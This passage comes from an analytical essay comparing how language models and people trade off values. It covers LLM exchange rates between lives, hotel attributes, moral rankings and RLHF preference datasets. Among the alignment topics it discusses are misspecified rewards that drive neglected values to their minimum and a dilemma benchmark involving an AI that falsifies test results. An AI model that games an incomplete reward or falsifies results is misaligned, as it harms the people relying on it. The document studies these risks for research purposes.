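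1. People behave as if they answered at random 30 percent of the time, as their repeated answers showed. GPT-5.4's repeated answers had correlations of 0.83 (direct) and 0.88 (reasoned), which imply 9 and 6 percent by the same method.
2. Two people with identical preferences would also have a correlation of 0.49. The actual figure is 0.22, so preferences must differ. If the split between the two stories varies from pair to pair according to a symmetric beta distribution, the gap implies the average minority of 20 percent mentioned earlier.
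3. A model with GPT-5.4's noise that always favored the majority's story would have a correlation with a random person of 0.38 (direct) or 0.39 (reasoned).
4. The actual correlations are 86 and 92 percent of these ceilings. The researchers interpret the percentages as the share of pairs in which GPT-5.4 correctly infers what the majority prefers.

These percentages are rough, with standard errors of 12 and 13 points. Neither differs significantly from 100 percent, and the first could be as low as 63. They also depend on how GPT-5.4 chose in the remaining pairs. If it favored the minority's story in those, each one would cancel out a correct answer, and the same correlations would mean that it matched the majority in 93 and 96 percent of pairs.

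The decomposition also counts an answer as noise only if it changes between attempts, so it counts a consistent bias as a preference. GPT-5.4 has at least one such bias. In the direct version, whether a story came first affected its choices about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

A model that always picks the majority's choice does not reproduce the population, because in an average pair a fifth of people prefer the other story. Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to recover individual differences by giving GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. Another version added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and similar matters. Neither version meaningfully improved the results.

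The next table compares rates of exchange calculated from the published coefficients. The first two rows show how much income the choices imply someone would give up for the attribute, relative to the human figure.

| | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 1 | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| No hardship at work | 1 | 0.69 | 1.75 |
| Correlation with a random person's choices | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

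If people would give up $2,000 of annual income to live a year longer, the model would give up about $2,900 according to its direct answers and about $4,500 according to its reasoned answers. Only the $4,500 differs significantly from the human figure, which is uncertain by about 30 percent. The model's valuations of everything else in a life, such as family and career, correlated with people's, more closely for the direct answers (R² of 0.84) than for the reasoned ones (0.58).

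Reasoning therefore made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices and worse at valuing attributes. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning focuses the model on the most striking features of a story, while trading income against years may depend more on intuition. A model can also predict choices well and still get the rate of exchange wrong, because predicting a choice only requires identifying the more attractive life, which is often clear from large differences in family or career. The rate is a ratio of two coefficients, and with reasoning, GPT-5.4 responded about twice as strongly to longevity as people did but slightly less to income.

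The researchers assumed that σ is 1, as in the human study. They also asked GPT-5.4 about many combinations of income and longevity to map those between which it is nearly indifferent. This map could be used to estimate σ for the model, but making one for people would be too expensive, so there is no human σ to compare it with.

### What a model will pay for a hotel room

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, studied how models choose on someone's behalf. They told three models that a user relied on them for all decisions, then had them choose one hotel room from each of 240 pairs. The room attributes came from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, which provides a human comparison. The table shows willingness to pay per night in Hong Kong dollars.

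| Attribute | Guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| One floor higher | 22 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
| Free smartphone | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

All three models put less weight on the view than the guests did, and more on the club and free cancellation. Reusens and colleagues use the guests only as a reference, since a traveler elsewhere might reasonably want something different. The models' figures differ from the guests' by anywhere from about a fifth to a factor of 13, and nobody could have known which were close without the human data.

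The club's value was high partly because its description was long, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails. When the researchers cut those details, Llama's figure fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A hotel could exploit this by describing its most profitable extras at length.

Information about the user had much larger effects. When the prompt described a business traveler whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. This probably reflects the traveler's indifference to price rather than a high value placed on the club, since a price coefficient near zero inflates every estimate of willingness to pay. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, as a person with lexicographic preferences would, so its choices didn't reveal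 a rate of exchange. Four smaller models gave unusable results even without a persona. They tended to choose whichever room came first, and some appeared to prefer higher prices.

### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied exchange rates to human lives and reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

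They derived this figure from pairwise choices. Each prompt described two states of the world, such as different numbers of people from two countries recovering from a terminal illness, and asked which the model would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a random utility model with normally distributed noise, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread s:

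chance of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For each country, they fitted a curve through the average utilities of different numbers of lives, N:

U = a·ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the ratio between the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves have the same height. If both curves have slope a = 1 and the Japanese curve is 2.3 higher, one Japanese life is worth e^2.3, or about ten, American lives. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake.

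Every option contained lives from only one country, so σ cannot be identified from the choices, as in the earlier example of cures and freed prisoners. These curves use logarithms, as the Cobb–Douglas function does, but that doesn't imply that σ is 1.

The ten-to-one figure is also sensitive to wording. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that the prompt did not say that choosing one group meant the other would die. The model might be judging which piece of news is more welcome. News that an American has recovered from malaria, for example, also reveals that an American caught malaria, which is rare and worrying. The reader reran the experiment with the released code and spelled out both consequences of each choice. The differences shrank:

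| GPT-4o's rate of exchange | Original wording | Both consequences stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The paper's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, so a prompt that rules out one group's survival describes different states and should produce different utilities. The author agreed that the paper should have made this clearer and that the models have no single utility function. The author also said that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

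*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) partly supports the reply by pointing out that different answers to two wordings are not evidence of inconsistency if readers could reasonably interpret the wordings differently. But this defense also weakens the original paper's conclusion. If the original prompt measured how welcome a piece of news is, ten to one is not the rate at which GPT-4o would let Americans die to save Japanese people. The reworded prompt comes closer to measuring that rate, and it produced much smaller differences, though in the same direction.

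Wording can also create apparent differences between models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study's trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. The original prompt asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?") and named the scenario instead of describing it. GPT-4o and the reasoning models all gave the utilitarian answer at least 99 percent of the time once the prompt described the scenario and no longer asked for advice.

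### Good and bad acts in one person

To learn about substitution, researchers need options that combine values. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such options from good and bad deeds. Their benchmark, the Moral Composition Arena, has a model judge which of two people is morally better. In one part, each person has done a single act, such as returning a lost wallet. In the other, each person has done two acts from different moral foundations, which are the categories of concern in a psychological theory of morality. The study used care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

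The researchers turned 29,134 choices by ten models into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated option wins. The researchers rated 229 single acts and 160 people who had each done two acts, then checked whether the sum of two acts' ratings predicted the rating of the person who did both.

The sums explained 73 percent of the variation in ratings. This is weaker support for addition than the figure suggests, because almost any rule that counts both acts would fit well. The researchers therefore looked for people whose sums were equal but whose ratings differed. An extreme virtue combined with a minor wrong had nearly the same average sum as two minor virtues (2,119 and 2,120), yet the person with the extreme virtue scored 35 points higher. On the usual Elo scale, that person would win about 55 percent of direct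 comparisons. All ten models gave this extra weight to extremes.

Twenty-five people answered five of the same comparisons and were more divided. They agreed with the models 62 percent of the time, and the confidence interval (49 to 76 percent) includes an even split. When one of the people being compared had clearly better acts overall, respondents agreed with the models 91 percent of the time.

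The premium looks like the opposite of what a finite σ predicts. Under a CES function, a balanced mixture is worth more than a lopsided one with the same total, unless the values are perfect substitutes, in which case the two are worth the same. The models preferred the lopsided one. But the totals are in Elo points, and the result could change on another scale. If Elo ratings understate the value of extreme virtues, adding the corrected values might predict the models' choices.

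Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of this explanation. They let a person's rating be a flexible curved function of the sum, which left the premium at 35 points. They also dropped acts that had won or lost every comparison, since a rating may understate how extreme such acts are, and the premium rose to 43. Neither test rules out the possibility that each act's rating has to be rescaled before the ratings are added. For every pair of foundations, the study combined four intensities of one with four of the other, which is enough for a cancellation test like the one for freedom and honesty. If the models' judgments clearly failed that test, no rescaling could make them additive.

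Comparing people who are each described by two acts also can't show whether models add or average the values of those acts. If a model adds them, a small kindness always improves the record of someone who has saved a life, but if it averages them, the kindness can make the record worse. Telling these rules apart would require comparing people described by different numbers of acts.

The results are less informative about the rates of exchange between foundations. Acts involving authority had the highest average rating (1,019) and acts involving sanctity the lowest (972), but these averages depend on how good or bad the chosen acts were. After allowing for the sums, people with a loyalty act scored about 10 points above the prediction and people with a care act about 9 below it. A 10-point gap changes the chance of winning by only about one percentage point. Estimating a rate would require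 finding how much more serious a breach of loyalty must be to match a given breach of care.

### Reading preferences from token probabilities

Researchers usually infer choice probabilities by asking the same question many times. A language model computes them before it answers. It gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, u, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(u_i/T) / Σ_j e^(u_j/T)

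The temperature, T, controls how random the output is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this way of sampling from the scores is exactly the logit model economists use for human choices, with the scores as utilities and the temperature as the amount of noise. When a model must answer A or B, a researcher who can see the scores can therefore read the difference in utility directly.

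The match is exact for any model, even an untrained one, because it comes from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The formula guarantees that we can assign utilities to the options within a single question. Whether the model has preferences depends on whether those utilities stay the same when the question changes.

Buchanan and Foster had twelve language models choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation. Every model preferred higher returns and lower risk. When two comparisons implied the result of a third, the models made the implied choice in 86 to 100 percent of cases. But when the two options were the same portfolio under different labels, nine of the twelve models gave one label more than 95 percent of the probability. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two also changed the odds between those two,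 by a factor of roughly 15 in the least stable model.

To measure the trade-off between return and risk, they averaged over both orders of the labels and fitted the function

V = μ − β·(s² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and s the standard deviation, both in percent. All twelve models were averse to risk (β was positive), but to different degrees. Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30. If the standard deviation rises to 35, the least risk-averse model would need a return of about 11.1 percent to make up for it, and the most risk-averse about 15.2 percent. The shape of the indifference curve again comes from the formula. For the models whose scores were available, the formula explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the utility differences, so it is at least a good description of them.

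Buchanan and Foster note that the instability changes a model's actual choices only when the model is close to indifferent. An investor loses little from a wrong choice between two almost equally good portfolios, but the instability matters more to a researcher, because choices near indifference determine a rate of exchange.

### Do the choices fit a ranking?

A model can have a rate of exchange between values only if it can rank its options. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this with violations of seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, which of two violations was worse and read the probabilities from the first token. The violations came in six levels of severity, and each pair appeared in both orders, so each model had twelve sets of 21 comparisons,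 or 60 sets across all five models.

The researchers applied three standards:

| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely answer in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking has at least 90 percent of the probability in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities could come from a mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. This count includes changes as small as a swap of two neighbors in a ranking of seven, but some changes were drastic. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the reversal and as the second least serious after it.

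Averaging each model's twelve sets removed this disorder. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, similar to most people's, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the twelve individual sets.

For example, suppose a model is certain that A is worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. When the options are presented in the opposite order, it is certain of the reverse each time. Both sets of answers are circular, but they average to 50 percent for every pair, which is consistent with indifference between all three.

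The finding seems to conflict with *Utility Engineering*, in which fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a circle in the largest models. Part of the difference is that *Utility Engineering* counts triples, while this study counts sets of seven principles. Each set contains 35 triples and fails if any of them forms a circle. If each triple had an independent 1.5 percent chance of forming a circle, about 40 percent of sets would fail, which matches the observed share. Circles tend to occur together, so the true rate per triple could be higher. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options before counting circles, and they compared outcomes as different as receiving a coffee mug and receiving $5,000, which are easier to rank than two moral violations of similar severity.

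Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to remove a preference for the first option, and Buchanan and Foster do it too. Averaging over levels of severity is harder to justify, because a model might reasonably rank mild and grave violations differently. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both, so their pooled result doesn't show how much of the inconsistency comes from option order alone. They also switched off reasoning in all five models, and acknowledge that the models might choose more consistently with it on.

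### From rates to elasticities

Language models sometimes trade values at rates close to people's, but so far nobody can tell in advance when they will. GPT-5.4's direct answers came closest, falling within 50 percent of the human figures for two attributes. Some of the hotel figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more. As with hypothetical bias in people, asking more questions doesn't correct such errors. Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend using models to test survey questions and choose attributes before paying respondents, and to complement human answers rather than replace them, which seems to be about as much as the evidence supports.

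The evidence supports fewer conclusions about σ. The life-story study fixed σ at 1, the hotel study used a linear function, and the exchange rates between lives came from single goods rather than mixtures. The Moral Composition Arena used mixtures, but on a scale with no natural unit. None of these studies shows whether models and people differ in how quickly an exchange rate changes with scarcity.

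We can't answer that question from the errors in the rates either. If a longer description makes a model overvalue club access by the same factor at every price, its σ will still be right, just as proportional exaggeration by people leaves σ unchanged. A model could also match the human rate at one point but differ from it as one value becomes scarce. To find out, researchers would have to ask people and models about the same mixtures at several ratios.

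Any such comparison would apply to only one version of a model, since training can change its trade-offs. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched both closely. *Utility Engineering* describes a similar experiment with political and social outcomes, in which training raised the same model's agreement with the majority of a simulated citizens' assembly from 73 to 91 percent. A language model played the assembly's members, using profiles from US census data, so any errors in how that model imitates people became part of the training target.

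## Do existing AI preference datasets record how values trade off?

Much of the training that shapes how a language model trades off values relies on people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of a language model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use the resulting preference dataset to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Annotators must often weigh one value against another, but the datasets rarely contain enough information to calculate a rate of exchange between the values, let alone an elasticity.

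### How a reward model learns from choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the usual procedure:

1. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, and marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.
2. The developer modifies a language model so that it produces a single number for each answer, the reward r.
3. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two rewards into the probability that a person would make the annotator's choice: P = 1/(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)).
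4. Training adjusts the model to make −ln(P) as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs.

If the chosen answer has a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1, P is 73 percent and the penalty −ln(P) is 0.31. Swapping the rewards lowers P to 27 percent and raises the penalty to 1.31, so training to reduce the penalty tends to raise the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's.

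This is the logit model again. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) derives it from a random utility model in which the reward is the utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that minimizing the penalty is maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model, which is also how researchers fit models to conjoint survey data.

In a conjoint survey, the utility V has a coefficient for each attribute, and the ratio of two coefficients is a rate of exchange. A reward model is a neural network that takes the whole text of an answer as input, so it has no coefficient for honesty or kindness. This is an advantage in one respect, because the developer doesn't have to assume that honesty and kindness are perfect substitutes.

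Researchers lack a record of how much honesty and kindness each answer contains. The scale of the rewards is also unknown, but a rate of exchange or an elasticity doesn't depend on it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that a logit fit also leaves the overall size of the coefficients undetermined.

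Pooling annotators also hides how each of them weighs the values. If 60 percent prefer the more honest of two answers, their rewards will differ by about 0.4. The difference is the same whether every annotator is nearly indifferent or 60 percent always put honesty first and 40 percent always put kindness first.

### Honesty and kindness in one pair

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a poem is good enough to send to a magazine. One answer says the rhymes are forced and the magazine will probably reject it. The other praises the poem's warmth and encourages the user to send it. An annotator chooses the critical answer.

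The dataset stores the question, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for it. An annotator who chose the critical answer may care more about honesty than kindness, but she may also have liked its detail or thought it kinder in the long run. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) raise the same problem with RLHF data in general, saying it is hard to tell which values an annotation represents and which others it incidentally includes.

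Now suppose a panel scores the critical answer 9 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and the encouraging one 4 and 8. If the annotator's preferences are CES and she chose without error, the label sets a minimum for the weight she puts on honesty, but the minimum depends on σ:

| σ | Weight on honesty needed to prefer the critical answer |
|---|---|
| Infinite | More than 0.50 |
| 1 | More than 0.55 |
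| 0.5 | More than 0.60 |
| 0 | No weight is enough |

A single label therefore isn't enough to separate the weight from σ, even when each answer is scored on both values. More labels would help only if the answers varied enough. Suppose the honesty and kindness scores of every answer add up to about 12, because blunt answers tend to be honest and flattering ones tend to be kind. The mix that annotators like best would reveal the rate at which they trade honesty for kindness at one point, as in a budget experiment with a single price, but little about how that rate changes. To estimate the change, researchers would also need answers that score high on both values or low on both.

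### How seldom researchers define values

Scoring an answer for honesty requires a definition of honesty, but alignment research often leaves values undefined. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 79 percent neither defined values nor described what the term meant, although 90 percent treated values as measurable. Preferences were used as a proxy for values in 82 percent.

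These percentages are rough. Two team members rated each paper, and they agreed only 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined value. The sample came from papers published up to 2024 that cited four influential works on human feedback and related methods, and it favored highly cited ones. Several teams have since built datasets that name the values at stake.

### Rankings from dilemmas

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and to list the values behind each action. The dataset covers 301 values. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked a dish you dislike. Eating it reflects care for the friend, and declining reflects honesty.

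Six language models chose an action in each dilemma. A model's score for a value is the percentage of the time it chose the action associated with that value, minus the percentage of the time it rejected that action. GPT-4-turbo scored 9.4 percent on truthfulness, which means it chose the truthful action about 55 percent of the time. Mixtral-8x7B scored −9.7 percent, which means it chose the truthful action about 45 percent of the time.

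Such scores can rank values, but each choice is between groups of values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a dilemma from the dataset in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is linked to six values, including honesty, courage and love, while silence is linked to three, including privacy. A model that chooses disclosure is scored as favoring all six, even if only one of them mattered. The score also ignores which values were on the other side, so a value will look important if the alternatives are mostly values the model gives little weight.

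*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang et al., 2025) uses Elo ratings, which correct for weak opponents by taking the strength of the opposing value into account. Its dataset, AIRiskDilemmas, has 3,000 dilemmas that an AI system might face, such as whether to report another AI for falsifying test results when reporting it would halt promising medical trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and sorted the values into 16 classes. The evaluation method, LitmusValues, ranks the classes by how often a model chooses the actions they support.

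Privacy ranked first or second in the choices of every flagship model tested. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values mattered more, privacy ranked 14th in both models' answers. Across all 16 value classes, the stated and revealed rankings had weak negative correlations (−0.12 and −0.32). This mismatch is a good reason to study choices as well as self-descriptions, but the revealed ranking depends on how much of each value is at stake in the dilemmas. If most of them set a serious breach of privacy against a small loss of creativity, privacy would rank above creativity even for a model that gave equal weight to equal amounts of each.

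Real-life dilemmas have the same limitation. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from an existing dataset of Reddit advice posts and used GPT-4o to label each option with one dominant value. Three language models consistently favored exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Each dilemma also includes a description of both options' benefits and drawbacks, which is closer to a record of amounts than a list of values is. Researchers would still have to put those benefits and drawbacks on a scale before estimating a rate of exchange.

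All three datasets were tested on language models' choices. Even a perfect ranking of values based on those choices would describe only the models' priorities, so developers would need human choices on the same dilemmas to know whether those priorities should change.

### Which value is wiser?

An earlier project asked people to compare values directly. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI system should answer contentious questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot turned each person's answers into a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. The cards describe values much more precisely. Honesty, for example, can mean admitting the limits of one's evidence on one card and speaking carefully to avoid being misunderstood on another.

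Participants then read stories in which someone moves from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and each arrow applies in a particular context.

The graph can rank some values within a context, but its arrows don't measure trade-offs. The researchers call one value wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. An arrow therefore shows that one value replaces another entirely, not how much of one people would give up for a little more of the other. The wiser value may itself strike a balance, for instance by describing when honesty should come before tact, but the graph doesn't show how much tact a given gain in honesty is worth.

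The researchers left out conflicts they could not resolve, about 4 percent of cases, although these would be the most useful for studying substitution. GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each change of values would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have encouraged people to agree.

### Separating values from style

If honest answers in a preference dataset are usually more formal, a model can predict most of the labels by learning to prefer formality. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make this kind of mistake. They showed a model up to 40 choices by an invented user who always preferred, say, formally worded options that avoided harm to informally worded ones that promoted justice. They then swapped the styles and asked whether the user would choose the informal option that avoided harm or the formal one that promoted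 justice.

The benchmark has 400 such combinations of values and styles, with 80 generated choices for each. Nine models, all released by mid-2025, predicted the option with the user's preferred value 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Showing them more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised their accuracy to 33 percent.

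The result is less damning than it looks because value and style were perfectly linked in the examples, so either prediction fits them. The researchers acknowledge that going by the value is not always the reasonable choice. In their human checks, they told participants which value the user preferred, so the checks don't show how people would do on the same task as the models. The models also learned from examples in a prompt rather than through training, so a reward model trained on many thousands of pairs could behave differently.

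The design solves one problem with the poem example by varying values independently of style, as a conjoint survey does with its attributes. But each option in the benchmark either embodies a value or doesn't, and the researchers decided in advance which value the user prefers. The data can be used to test whether a model recovers that order, but they contain no rate at which the user would trade one value for another.

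### How training moves several values at once

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) studies how changing one of a model's values affects the others. Each of the 29,568 items in the dataset combines a social scene, one of 56 values and an action that expresses or suppresses that value. The model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention, such as adding examples to its prompt or training it on preferences. The researchers convert the ratings to scores between −1 and 1, then average the scores for each of ten broader values.

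One of their measures divides the average change in another value by the gain in the target value. If training raises a model's score for security by 0.2 and lowers its score for stimulation by 0.1, the result is −0.5. This means that the training method lowers stimulation by half a point for each point of security it adds, not that anyone would accept that trade. The measure corresponds to the income the town loses per point of equality when it raises taxes on the rich, which is separate from the income a resident would give up for that point. A developer would need both rates to decide whether the training is worthwhile.

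The "tax" in the title instead measures how strongly changes in the values are correlated across scenes. Two versions of a small Qwen model, saved at different points in the same training run, had similar gains on the target (0.120 and 0.109) but different taxes (0.126 and 0.158). The differences are modest, since nearly all the reported taxes lie between 0.09 and 0.16, and repeated prompting runs typically varied by 0.01 to 0.02. The tax also treats values that rise together the same as values that move in opposite directions, so a high tax need not mean that gains on one value came with losses on another.

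The ratings also don't come from people. Twenty-seven annotators judged the quality of 54 items, but none said how much stimulation they would give up for security. Human answers to that question could be compared with the changes that training causes.

### Adding a compromise

Estimating σ requires options that mix two values in different proportions. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing them. It adds two options to each of 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half adapted from AIRiskDilemmas. The compromise option keeps an important aim from each side, and the reframed option changes the conflict, for example by bringing in a person the dilemma had overlooked. Five people and 15 language models answered each dilemma.

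The table shows how often one of the two added options won:

| | Options written by people | Options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| Language models (average of 15) | 41% | 82% |

The two columns cover different dilemmas, so the gap between them may have causes other than authorship. Still, people's choices hardly differed between the columns, while the models chose the added options twice as often when GPT-5 had written them. A developer who used AI-written options and AI judges could easily conclude that the judges preferred one value over another when they actually preferred a certain kind of writing.

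The values behind people's choices shifted too. In the film dilemmas, the share of wisdom rose by 5.8 percentage points and that of justice fell by 3.7. If compromises tend to express wisdom, offering them will raise its share even when everyone's preferences stay the same, so these changes don't show that people changed their minds about justice.

The Bradley–Terry model may also fit poorly when people have extra options. Like the second rich town in the conjoint example, a compromise that resembles the honest answer will probably draw more people away from that answer than from the kind one. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) points out that a logit model can't predict such choices correctly when the utilities of the options are correlated. Choi and colleagues' data include two-option and four-option choices for the same dilemmas, so researchers could look for this effect there,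 but they would need to pool the dilemmas because five people per dilemma is too few to detect it.

A finite σ favors balanced mixtures, but people who treat values as perfect substitutes may also prefer a compromise if it preserves enough of each value. Suppose the chatbot had a third answer to the question about the poem, which gently names the poem's faults and suggests a revision. If it scored 7 for honesty and 7 for kindness, a person who weights the values equally would prefer it to both original answers even if she saw the values as perfect substitutes, since its total is 14 and theirs is 12. If it scored 6 on both, she would prefer it only if σ is finite. Choi and colleagues asked their writers to preserve aims from both sides but did not measure how much of each survived, so the popularity of these compromises is compatible with any σ.

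## How could a dataset be built to measure substitution, and what would it change?

An AI system with slightly wrong weights may do little harm, while one that assumes the wrong elasticity can do a lot. Suppose a system divides ten units of a resource between two values that deserve equal weight, and each unit buys one unit of either value. The developer uses a linear reward with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The system puts all ten units into the first value, because every unit earns slightly more there. How much this costs depends on the true σ:

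| True σ | Utility of five and five | Utility of ten and zero |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1.7 (the estimate for nature and consumption) | 5 | 1.9 |
| 1 or less | 5 | 0 |

The small error in the weights matters only because the reward is linear. With the same weights and the correct σ of 2, the system would choose 5.2 and 4.8, and utility would be within 0.1 percent of the maximum.

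The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. If the values are perfect substitutes but the developer assumes a σ of 1, the system divides the units in proportion to the weights and loses at most about 17 percent of the possible utility. The loss can be much larger when one value takes far fewer units to achieve than the other, so a low σ isn't always a safe default. Developers also usually penalize a language model for moving far from its starting point during training, which makes the model less likely to sacrifice one value completely.

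### Values missing from the reward

A reward can also leave out a value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose reward depends on only some of the attributes a person cares about, in a world where limited resources force trade-offs. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every missing attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could still lower a missing attribute to raise a rewarded one.

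Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the platform ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. Utility falls by 29 percent, to 14.1, even though the four attributes are perfect substitutes. If σ were 1, utility would fall to zero.

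A second theorem shows that optimizing any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any given level when two conditions hold. The missing attributes must be able to fall far enough, and the states that are both possible and good enough for the person must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition fails if the resource limit and the indifference curves are both straight lines, because the person could then keep exchanging one value for another without becoming worse off. Neglecting a value is therefore dangerous when either the resource limit or the person's preferences are curved, but σ describes only the curvature of preferences.

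Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person can gain by changing the reward at regular intervals to suit the current state. Someone who keeps raising the reward for whatever has become scarce is manually adjusting the rate of exchange between values, which is the change that a finite σ describes. A reward with a fitted σ could make that adjustment automatically for the values it includes, but it can't protect a value that nobody included.

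### The smooth minimum and the fragility of value

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, has proposed combining some preferences with a smooth minimum, a formula whose result stays close to the score of the least satisfied preference. A person who wants to reduce both poverty and the risk of human extinction might be content to follow a weighted sum and work only on whichever does more good. But someone who values both generosity and reading would object to a plan under which they never read again.

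One version averages two satisfaction levels, u and v, with weights proportional to e^−u and e^−v. Levels of 5 and 5 score 5, while 10 and 0 score less than 0.001. This resembles a CES function with a very low σ, except that raising one satisfaction level can lower the score, which cannot happen in a CES function with positive weights. For example, with u at 5, raising v from 6 to 10 lowers the score from 5.27 to 5.03.

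In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong argues that an AI system should learn how people exchange preferences at different levels of fulfillment, including levels far from their present ones, and then find a general formula that smooths out the noise. He argues that nobody should pick the formula in advance. He is in effect asking for data on σ, including whether it is constant.

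The elasticity of substitution, σ, also matters in the debate about whether human value is fragile, meaning that a future optimized hard for slightly wrong values would be almost worthless. One argument for fragility is that value has several dimensions, such as sympathy and the capacity for boredom, and losing any one of them would destroy most of the total. Whether that is true depends largely on σ. With ten equally weighted values at the same level, losing one leaves 90 percent of utility if they are perfect substitutes, 81 percent if σ is 2, 53 percent if σ is 1.2, and nothing if σ is 1 or less.

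Other parts of the debate don't depend on σ, including whether a system's concept of honesty matches ours, whether anyone will optimize that hard, and whether several systems with different values would keep each other in check.

The loss from being "slightly wrong" also depends on the kind of error. In the ten-unit example, if two agents treat the values as perfect substitutes, one with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other with the reverse, they would choose opposite extremes. Yet each would lose only about 4 percent under the other's choice. If both had a σ of 2, they would choose nearly the same split and lose even less. The large losses come from getting σ wrong or leaving a value out.

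### What the dataset should contain

Suppose an AI system advises a charity on programs that give children more years of healthy life and more years of schooling. Both values have natural units, with zero meaning no gain. A dataset for estimating σ between them could follow this design:

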